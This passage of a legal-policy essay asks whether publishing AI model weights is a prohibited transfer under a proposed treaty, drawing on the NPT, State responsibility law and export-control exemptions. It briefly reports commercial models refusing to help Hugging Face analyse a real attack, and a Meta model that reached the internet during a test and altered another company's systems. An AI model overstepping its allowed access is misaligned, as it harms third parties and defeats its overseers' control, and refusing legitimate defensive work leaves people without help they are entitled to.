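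A developer can reconsider publishing a model's weights only until it uploads them. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model in 2019, whereas Moonshot offered K3 through its hosted service at once and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot followed nearly the same timetable for K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay gives outsiders time to test a model while its developer can still change its mind.

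### How far open models trail closed ones

What published weights add to the world also depends on how capable the models are. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from 18 suited to a technically minded beginner to 8 that normally require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

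AISI also tested models on simulated computer networks, which they had to attack without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

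The estimate covers only cyber skills, and only models up to the middle of 2026. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat them on the same schedule. The joint test of K3 suggests that open models had not done so by July. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which the public versions keep.

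Later and broader measures put the gap at about two to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, which also tracks general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores that the best open models had on 3 December.

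| Estimate | What it compares | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | Best open models | About 4.4 months |
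| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General capability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew because nobody had published anything better since. An average also hides large differences between tasks. On a test of practical work at a computer terminal, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi scored 39.4 without tools against 65.8 for a closed rival. These comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves, so the distance to the best existing AI is larger.

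Publishing weights gives a State without its own frontier developer something close to the best commercial product of a few months earlier, which is much more than any of the published weapon documents gave their readers. It may give very little to a State that already has such a developer, and some economists and security researchers think this weakens the case for keeping weights private.

### When rivals can soon build the same model

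The most developed version of this argument is a mathematical model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four things a laboratory can do with a powerful AI model: keep it behind a hosted service, give it to selected defenders first, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Keeping the model private delays only people who can't get something similar another way. A well-funded government may steal the weights, train its own model or use a foreign release, but a small hospital's security team has to wait.

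Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each find a substitute at a random time, independently of one another and with a constant chance per year. If that rate is λ, the average wait is 1/λ years. Publication gives everyone the model at once, so the capability it is expected to add for a group, measured t years later, is

added capability = q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the probability that it would still have had no substitute. With Commey's illustrative figures, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95, q = 1.10) and defenders about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70, q = 0.95). After one year, publication has added 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47 for the defenders. If the adversaries could build an equivalent in three months on average (λ = 4), publication would add only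 about 0.02 for them and still 0.47 for the defenders.

That does not yet favour publication. Commey includes a third group, opportunistic attackers, who would never have obtained a substitute and so gain almost the full benefit of a release. The calculation also includes a one-off penalty for open release because nobody can undo it. Safeguards still have some value, since they may deter a casual attacker even if a sophisticated one removes them.

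With the baseline figures, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then publication with minimal restrictions. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, the head start in 31.3, permanent control in 18.3 and minimal restrictions in 6.8. Commey chose the ranges instead of estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control was best almost as often as publication with safeguards.

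The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work. If they finish installing protection at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability that they finish before it ends and before an adversary finds a substitute is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

At the baseline rate of μ = 2.5, or about five months on average, a four-month head start succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a seven-month head start succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Against adversaries who need three months, even an unlimited head start would succeed only 38 per cent of the time.

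In the extreme case where a hostile State already has an equivalent model, keeping the weights private does not reduce that State's capability and only deprives defenders. Publication with safeguards is better if its yearly benefits, minus opportunistic misuse, exceed the one-off cost multiplied by the discount rate. With Commey's baseline cost of 0.38 and discount rate of 0.35, the net benefit must exceed about 0.13 a year.

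An incident in July 2026 gives the argument some practical support. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but they refused to process the attacker's real commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In Commey's terms, Delangue and Papadatos disagree about μ, which nobody has measured.

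Commey's assumption that the groups find substitutes independently is doubtful. When Moonshot publishes a model that matches the best closed model of a few months earlier, adversaries and defenders get it on the same day, and the adversaries' advantage in speed largely disappears. Commey's model also describes a single laboratory deciding alone. A treaty that stopped every developer from publishing would close one of the main routes to a substitute, so the argument that rivals will soon have an equivalent model anyway is weaker against a treaty than against one company's restraint. The argument still applies to States that can train an equivalent themselves and either stay outside the treaty or cheat.

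### What turns on the answer

If weights are the forbidden object, the ban on transfer applies however soon the recipient could have built the same thing. Under the NPT, the United States may not give Britain a warhead even though Britain already has its own. A government laboratory that published a covered model's weights would be in breach once anyone downloaded them, even a student without the hardware to run the model.

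If weights are only a means of making the prohibited object, the publisher's defence is much stronger. The ban on assistance probably requires knowledge and a real contribution to a particular State's efforts, so the case would depend on whether that State has the hardware to run the model and how far its own developers lag behind. A State with its own frontier developer has gained a few months at most, and one without a suitable data centre has gained nothing it can use yet. The accuser's case would be strongest against a publisher whose model went to a State that has the chips but could not have trained the model itself, because the download saved that State the hundreds of millions of dollars that development costs.

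Treating weights like fissile material would lead to a different rule. Under Article III of the NPT, a State may supply nuclear material for peaceful purposes if inspectors can keep track of it. A similar rule for AI could allow delivery of weights to a vetted hospital or university that accepts inspection. Publication could not meet that condition, because nobody would know who had the copies. The sample clause contains no such rule, so drafters would have to add one.

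The reading that treats weights as the object fits the sample clause best. The clause's threshold will usually measure the computation used in training, which produces the weights. If the weights were not the covered model, the part of the clause on transfer would apply to little more than delivering a server with the model already installed. The British delegate's test during the NPT negotiations, whether a State acquires its own independent capability, also supports this reading for any State that has or can rent the necessary chips. A publisher could still argue that a file is not a "model" until it runs, unless the treaty defined "model" to include weights.

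Some releases would fall under both parts of the clause. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. If a model like that exceeded the threshold, anyone who downloaded the release would have both the finished model and instructions for making another.

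## Does a State breach the duty when a private developer publishes?

The sample clause binds only States, and Moonshot, Z.AI, Mistral and OpenAI are companies. To hold a State responsible for a company's upload, an accuser has to show either that the upload counts as the State's own act under international law or that the State had a separate duty to stop it.

### When a publisher's act counts as the State's

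The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out whose acts count as the State's. Article 4 covers every organ of the State, central or provincial. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government to which the law gives some governmental power, such as a company that runs a prison, when they are using that power. Under Article 8, a State is responsible for the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a State later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

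A government laboratory is normally an organ of the State, so its release of weights is the State's act. This is true even if the director ignored an order to keep the weights secret, because Article 7 makes the State responsible for officials who exceed their authority. Public universities are harder to classify. Domestic law largely determines whether they are organs, and publishing research is not usually an exercise of governmental power. The Swiss consortium that released a national model would raise this problem.

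A State-funded company is usually separate from the State. The ICJ (2007) judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia shows how much an accuser must prove. Serbia gave the Bosnian Serb forces money and military support and paid some of their officers' salaries, but the Court did not treat those forces as Serbian organs because they were not in "complete dependence" on Serbia. The Court held that Article 8 did not apply either, because it requires an accuser to show that the State gave instructions or exercised "effective control" for each operation in which the violations occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test, "overall control", for organised military groups, but the ICJ declined to adopt it for State responsibility.

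By this standard, a ministry that supplied a developer with chips and grants would not be responsible for a release that the developer's managers chose. Owning the company would not make the ministry responsible either. The Commission's commentary makes an exception where a State uses its ownership specifically to achieve a particular result, as a ministry would if it voted its shares in favour of publishing a named model.

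A grant contract that requires publication is a borderline case. If it names the model, it looks like an instruction to publish. If publication is a standard term for everything the programme funds, the government could say it had only set a general policy. That defence seems weak where the term is binding, because the company then has to publish.

When an independent company publishes a model, the release is not the State's act unless the State later adopts it. The leading example is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ held in 1980 that the militants' initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's act when its leaders approved it and decided to prolong it. Praise alone is not enough, so President Xi's call to encourage open-source AI, the day after Kimi K3's release, did not make the release China's act. A government that copied the weights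 to its own public server, however, would be making a new transfer itself.

An anonymous leaker who works for a company does not act for the State. Under Article 7, a government scientist who leaks weights acts for the State only if the scientist acted in an official capacity. A 1929 arbitration held Mexico responsible for two officers who killed a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after he refused to give them money. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it. A scientist who copies weights with an official password also uses means that the job provides, but does so secretly and without claiming any authority, which looks more like theft by an employee.

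The accuser would also have to identify the leaker. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, including evidence of who acted for the State. A court might accept weaker evidence in a dispute about model weights, but an upload under a false name would prove little about who leaked them.

| Publisher | Is the release the State's own act? | What a duty to prevent would add |
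|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Yes | Little, because the transfer limb already applies |
| State-funded company | Only if the State ordered or controlled the release, or the company was using governmental power | A duty to use the influence that funding brings |
| Independent company | No, unless the State later adopts it | A duty to take reasonable steps once the risk is apparent |
| Anonymous leaker | Possibly, if an official; otherwise no | A duty to require reasonable security beforehand |

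### A duty to stop other people

Article I of the NPT bars nuclear-weapon States from transferring nuclear weapons but does not require them to stop others from doing so. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2009 article on the regulation of companies, Masters gives two reasons why the treaty does not address private persons. First, lawyers assumed that only States could make treaties or be subject to international law. Second, only public bodies could build nuclear weapons at the time. The second reason does not apply to AI, because private companies make most of the leading models.

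The silence caused practical problems even in the nuclear field. Khan's smuggling network spread its orders among companies in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and Germany. Only some of the suppliers knew what the parts were for. Masters reports that some of the sales broke no existing law.

The biological and chemical weapons conventions deal with private persons more directly. Article IV of the biological convention requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of the weapons within its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not list transfer, although a person who received a weapon would be acquiring it.

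Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the party itself may not do under the convention, including transferring chemical weapons. The party must enforce this ban with criminal penalties and apply them to its citizens abroad. If the sample clause came with a similar article and publication counted as a transfer, every party would have to make it a crime to publish covered weights. Miotti's treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues also require governments to stop private developers from doing what these texts ban.

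The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) created similar duties for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must not support non-State actors that try to obtain such weapons, must pass and enforce laws against private manufacture and transfer, and must control related materials. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the resolution is legally binding on all UN members, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties.

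Some model weights could be "related materials", although they are not weapons of these kinds. The UN Security Council defined related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use such weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". A model that could help someone design a pathogen would meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if an international arrangement covered it or a government put it on a control list.

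The definition doesn't specify whose list counts. If each State's own list counts, a government that never listed model weights would have no duty to control them under this part of the resolution. Masters doubted whether the committee supervising the resolution had the authority to define the term, but the definition is in the resolution itself, so it has the Council's authority.

The resolution defines a non-State actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A company that published a model under a government licence might therefore not count as a non-State actor, but someone who leaked the same file would.

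An accuser might argue that the sample clause implies a duty to prevent private transfers, since a ban on government releases achieves little if companies may publish the same models. The NPT's history supports this argument somewhat, because the United States did not defend private transfers when it rejected Egypt's proposed duty on companies and individuals. The negotiators may have left the duty out because they thought national laws made it unnecessary.

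This gives drafters a good reason to write the duty into the treaty, but gives a court only a weak reason to read it in if they leave it out. States already have several models for such a duty, so omitting it from an AI treaty would look deliberate. The ICJ did find an unwritten duty in the Genocide Convention, reasoning that States which promise to prevent genocide must also have promised not to commit it. That reasoning does not work in reverse, because a State can promise not to do something without promising to stop everyone else from doing it. The word "indirectly" would cover a State that used a company as its go-between, but not one that merely allowed the company to publish.

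Human rights law may already require governments to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that States must guard against AI threats to life whether the developers are public or private, and cites a duty to take "adequate measures of protection, including continuous supervision". Such a duty would depend on how dangerous a model is rather than how much computation was used to train it, so it could cover a small model that helped people make a weapon but would not cover a harmless model above the treaty's threshold. The duty also lets governments choose their measures, so supervision short of a ban might satisfy it.

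### How much prevention is enough

If the drafters added a promise to prevent transfers by anyone under a party's jurisdiction, the best guide to what this would require is the Bosnia judgment, because the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica even though it cleared Serbia of complicity. But the Court confined its analysis to the Genocide Convention and warned that duties of prevention vary with the wording of each treaty.

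The Court treated prevention as a duty of conduct, not of result. A State must use "all means reasonably available" to it, but is not in breach simply because it fails. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the State's capacity to influence the people concerned, which is affected by its distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. The duty starts when the State learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

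On 14 July 1995 the European Union negotiator Carl Bildt told Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica. The Court did not find proof that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men there, but thought the serious risk must have been clear to them. Serbia had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and could not show that it had taken any initiative to stop them.

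A developer's home government usually has much more power over it than Serbia had over a foreign army. The government can demand tests, order a delay or prosecute. If a company announced that it would publish a covered model, the government could hardly deny knowing the risk. Kimi K3's weights were released eleven days after the model became available as a hosted service. That would be enough time for an emergency order, though perhaps not for a careful evaluation. The country where the distribution platform is based would also have some influence, and both governments could be in breach over the same upload.

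The ICJ has held that a State that did nothing cannot excuse itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, partly because several States acting together might have succeeded. A government therefore could not defend its failure to ban publication by arguing that a foreign rival was about to publish an equivalent model. The American government could not rely on its constitutional protection of free speech either, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a State from using its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. It would have to raise the problem before joining, or enter a reservation that the treaty allowed.

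A government that licensed developers, inspected their security and prosecuted violations would probably have met the duty even if an employee evaded the controls and leaked a model. So publication by a private developer would not automatically put the State in breach, even under a treaty that required the State to prevent it. The accuser would always have to examine what the government knew and did. Replacing "prevent" with "ensure" might not change this. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also interpreted a State's responsibility "to ensure" that contractors follow the rules as a duty of conduct.

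A State breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event also happens. A government that did not regulate its developers would not breach that duty if none of them published a covered model. A duty to pass laws, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, is stricter in this respect, because a State can breach it before anyone publishes a model.

### Licences, grants and official encouragement

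Even if a company's upload is not an act of the State, the State's licence or grant for it is. But the assistance limb covers only help to other States, so helping a company to publish is not enough to breach it. The accuser must connect that help to another State that obtained the model.

A government that has no rules on publication would not be giving assistance by doing nothing. The ICJ distinguished complicity, which always requires a positive act, from a failure to prevent, which can consist of an omission. A government that examines a model and approves its release has acted, and it may have learned from the examination exactly what the model can do and who wants it. Without a duty to prevent, the clause would therefore expose a careful regulator to more legal risk than a government that never examined the model. Drafters could reduce this effect by adding such a duty.

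Whether a State breaches the duty by funding a developer depends largely on when the State knew what would follow. The ICJ had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica used resources from Serbia's general policy of support, but it did not find Serbia complicit because it lacked proof of what Serbia knew at the time. A ministry that funds a model long before anyone decides to publish it would have a similar defence. The defence weakens if the grant requires publication, or if the ministry keeps supplying chips after the developer has announced a release that a particular foreign government plans to use.

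Encouragement could create liability more easily, because the clause forbids encouraging another State to acquire a covered model as well as helping it do so. A minister's speech in favour of open-source AI probably does not count, because it is aimed mostly at developers and the public. An official invitation to foreign governments to build public services on a named, publicly downloadable covered model fits the clause's wording closely. If downloading the weights counts as acquiring the model, the invitation could be a breach even though an independent company trained and published the model.

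### What a State could still owe after the release

Under Articles 30 and 31 of the Commission's articles, a State responsible for a breach must stop it if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation for the injury caused. Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, and satisfaction may be an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology.

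A State can stop supplying the file by taking it down from its own server or ordering a company under its jurisdiction to do so. Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, which would require deleting every copy. Article 35 excuses a State from restitution to the extent that it is materially impossible, so other parties could still ask the State to remove the copies it can reach.

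Compensation would require proof that the publication caused a particular loss. In the Bosnia case, the ICJ awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre because it could not conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have averted it. The court treated a declaration of the breach as appropriate satisfaction. If someone used a published model in a cyberattack on a State's hospitals, that State would face the same difficulty, because the attacker might have obtained a similar model elsewhere.

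Commey's formula suggests how quickly such a claim might weaken. At the baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, the chance that an attacker would still have had no substitute halves after ln 2 / 0.95 ≈ 0.73 years, or about nine months. If attackers need only three months on average to find a substitute, it halves after about two months. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a claim would be strongest for damage that occurs soon after the release. The State could thus still avoid paying compensation by arguing that rivals would soon have had the same model, even though that argument fails as a defence to the breach itself.

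The Court has sometimes made causation easier to prove. In 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, it required Uganda to show that injuries in Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, did not result from Uganda's failure to keep order there. A State that allowed a model's release does not control the places where people misuse the model, so a court might not shift the burden of proof in the same way.

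Article 48 would allow other parties to the treaty to demand an end to the breach even if they had suffered no loss, because the duty protects a common interest. A State injured by the breach could also take countermeasures, such as withholding trade benefits it owes the responsible State under another agreement. The Commission left open whether uninjured parties may do the same. Countermeasures must be proportionate and aim to make the responsible State comply rather than punish it. They would have to end once that State had removed the file, changed its rules and paid any compensation due, even though the copies remained in use.

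A court order before publication would be more useful than any of these remedies. Bosnia filed its case on 20 March 1993, and the ICJ issued its first emergency order nineteen days later, on 8 April. If a government had applied on the day Kimi K3 appeared as a hosted service, an order at that speed would have come eight days after the weights were published. The Court would also need jurisdiction. The Genocide Convention gave Bosnia a right to bring its dispute to the ICJ, but neither the NPT nor the sample clause has such a provision.

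## Why do many technology controls exempt what has been published?

Export controls give open-weight developers their best argument against a strict reading of the sample clause. Governments use these controls to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from dangerous buyers, but most exempt technology that anyone can already obtain. Even the governments most worried about proliferation apply this exemption. If they do not treat publishing nuclear technology as a transfer, it seems odd to assume they would treat publishing an AI model as one.

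### How the exemptions work

The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have agreed common conditions for nuclear exports. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces the group's main guidelines and names 48 participating governments, including all five nuclear-weapon States. The guidelines contain a "trigger list" of material and equipment such as uranium, reactors and enrichment plants. Under the guidelines, suppliers should control technology directly associated with a listed item as strictly as the item itself, as far as their national law permits. The technology controls do not cover basic scientific research or information "in the public domain".

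Technology or software is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. A company could therefore send a foreign customer a published article on reactor design without permission, but would need permission to send unpublished drawings of the same reactor.

The exemption covers only information, so a reactor vessel remains controlled even if its drawings have been published. The guidelines deal with exports for peaceful purposes, which Article III(2) of the NPT allows under safeguards, and not with the warheads that Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring to anyone. They are therefore a useful precedent only if model weights resemble a design rather than the weapon itself.

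The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, has the same exemption for technology and software. Neither group's lists are binding treaties, so each government has to put them into its own law. South Africa, for example, printed the NSG's wording on the public domain and basic research in its official gazette.

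The American version is more detailed. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The current text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public, for instance through a library, an open conference or a website, with no restrictions on passing it on. The regulations do not apply to such "published" material, so nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere. The rule has two exceptions, for encryption software and for files used to make guns.

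Most open-weight releases would meet these conditions, but some might not. A licence that forbids military use restricts what people do with the weights, not whether they may share them. A licence that forbids downloaders to share the file restricts dissemination, even if anyone can download it from the developer. Giving the weights only to vetted researchers would also fail to meet the conditions, so the rule favours the widest release over a more careful one.

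### Whether the first upload is exempt

It is unclear whether the words "has been made available" in the NSG's definition cover only material that was public before the exporter acted. If so, others may freely pass on a published file, but the first person to publish it still needs permission. The Dutch government took a similar view when it required an export licence for Ron Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript.

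The American exemption is broader. It counts "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public" as publication, so uploading a file is enough to exempt it. An official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) also discussed exports of technology that "has been or will be published". Before publication, authors may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign reviewers if they intend to make it public once it is accepted. A related section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

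A developer could still export weights before publishing them, for example by sending them to a foreign contractor for testing a week before release. The exemption for manuscripts also covers "some other representation of knowledge", which might include weights, but only when the recipient is a reviewer, a conference organiser or somebody doing fundamental research. A commercial tester would probably be none of these.

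The exemption also does not give anyone permission to publish, because other laws can still prohibit it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a researcher whose Department of Energy grant requires the department's clearance before publication. That requirement does not bring the paper under the export rules, but publishing without clearance could bring penalties under other laws. The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons data is one such law.

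### Encryption code

Software was the first technology to test these rules, because a program can be both a text that people read and a tool that a machine runs. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the US State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department classed encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government was restricting his freedom of speech.

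President Clinton moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996, but it did not get the usual exemption for published material. The 2001 questions and answers explicitly excluded it. Commerce's rules defined the "export" of encryption software to include putting it on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out.

In 1997 the US Commerce Department told Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland, Ohio, that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence. He would need one for an electronic version if it contained working encryption code. The information was the same, but a foreign reader of the printed chapter would have to type in the program before running it.

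The courts mostly sided with the publishers but did not settle the matter. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on Bernstein's speech. The court set that decision aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

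Those rules, issued in January 2000, let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they emailed the government the web address or a copy. In 2021 Commerce dropped the email requirement, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography. The 2000 rules also provided that posting the code where anyone could download it did not by itself establish "knowledge" of a forbidden export, such as one to a country under embargo. This is useful evidence for the assistance limb, because it suggests that at least one government distinguished between knowing that somebody abroad might download a file and knowing that a particular country would.

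A developer could hope for the same result with model weights, but the free-speech argument is harder to make. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, whereas hardly anybody could learn anything by reading trillions of numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. Because the argument is about the American constitution, it explains why the United States might refuse to join a treaty that banned publication, or insist on an exception, but it has little to do with what "transfer" means.

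### Gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days, after people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, the State Department told the group to take them down. The department administers the export rules for weapons, which are separate from the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules. The weapons rules also exempt material in the public domain, but the department's position was that posting the files could be an export to foreigners, and that the group could not avoid the rules by putting the files in the public domain itself.

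In 2015 the State Department proposed to write this position into its regulations, so that material published without authorisation would not count as public. It left the change out of its 2016 revision. Defense Distributed had meanwhile sued the department. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeal court refused to suspend the controls during the case, partly because nobody could undo a release if the government later won. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several American states sued and blocked it.

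In January 2020 the government moved many firearms to the Commerce Department's list, where the ordinary exemption for published material would have released the files from control. Section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) excluded only encryption from that exemption. Commerce added a second exclusion, so files posted online remain controlled if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer to produce a gun or its frame.

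Of the existing rules, this one comes closest to a ban on publishing weights. It withdraws the exemption from files that a machine can use directly but keeps it for descriptions that a skilled person has to interpret. A file of weights is like a gun file in this respect, because anyone with suitable chips and standard software can download it and run it. Commerce made this exception with one paragraph, so a government that wanted to control published weights could write a similar one.

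### American rules on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the opposite approach to AI by creating a control on the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the government would normally approve licences for a group of favoured countries and refuse them for all others.

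These controls did not apply to published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the rule, which excluded from the entry any model "that has been 'published' as defined in § 734.7(a)". Private weights derived from a published model were mostly exempt too, though ArentFox Schiff notes an exception for some.

Under this rule, an American company could have needed a licence to send a covered file to one laboratory in Brazil, and would probably have been refused, but it would have needed no licence to put the same file online for anyone in the world. That result is hard to reconcile with a ban meant to limit who has the model. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that the rule also gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to turn to open models, because weights trained on American-controlled chips escaped the controls if their developer published them.

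*The Open Weight Paradox* considers exemptions like this one more important than the threshold and thinks they made the rule largely symbolic. At first the exemption can have made little difference, though. By the essay's own estimate, 10²⁶ operations was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, so no published model would have needed it. Even Kimi K3 may not need it. If each token passes through 16 of the model's 896 experts, it uses roughly 2.8 trillion × 16/896 = 50 billion parameters, leaving aside the parts that every token uses. Reaching the threshold would then take about

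10²⁶ / (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 330 trillion, which is 22 times the 15 trillion tokens that a smaller open model might use.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it. That document states that the government never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights, number 4E091, was also removed. The 2025 rule is therefore evidence only of how one government thought weights should be treated.

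In between, the government used a different route to restrict two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Lawfare, this order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, under a licence with almost no restrictions. The government lifted its order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

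Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. A user of a hosted model receives answers but never the weights, so the company has arguably not released any technology. The essay argues that access to the weights themselves probably is a release. It also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on § 734.7, the exemption for published technology, but that seems unlikely to succeed for a hosted model whose weights nobody outside the company can download. The exemption would have been much more useful if Anthropic had already published the weights. The regulations would then no longer have applied to them, and the government would have lost both its main legal basis for an order and the practical means to enforce one.

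American safety reviews may also favour open models. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies were exempt from the administration's new, voluntary reviews of frontier models. Outsiders could not check this against the official document, because the White House had no plans to release it. The document was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

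In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the programme "apparently" excludes open-weight models and assumes that the exclusion covers Chinese ones, which Hess's report does not establish. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group for small technology companies, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing that model less strictly because its weights will be public. If the exclusion is real, it reflects a view about competition and regulation, which officials could hold while still believing that an upload transfers the weights.

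### Where controls can still work

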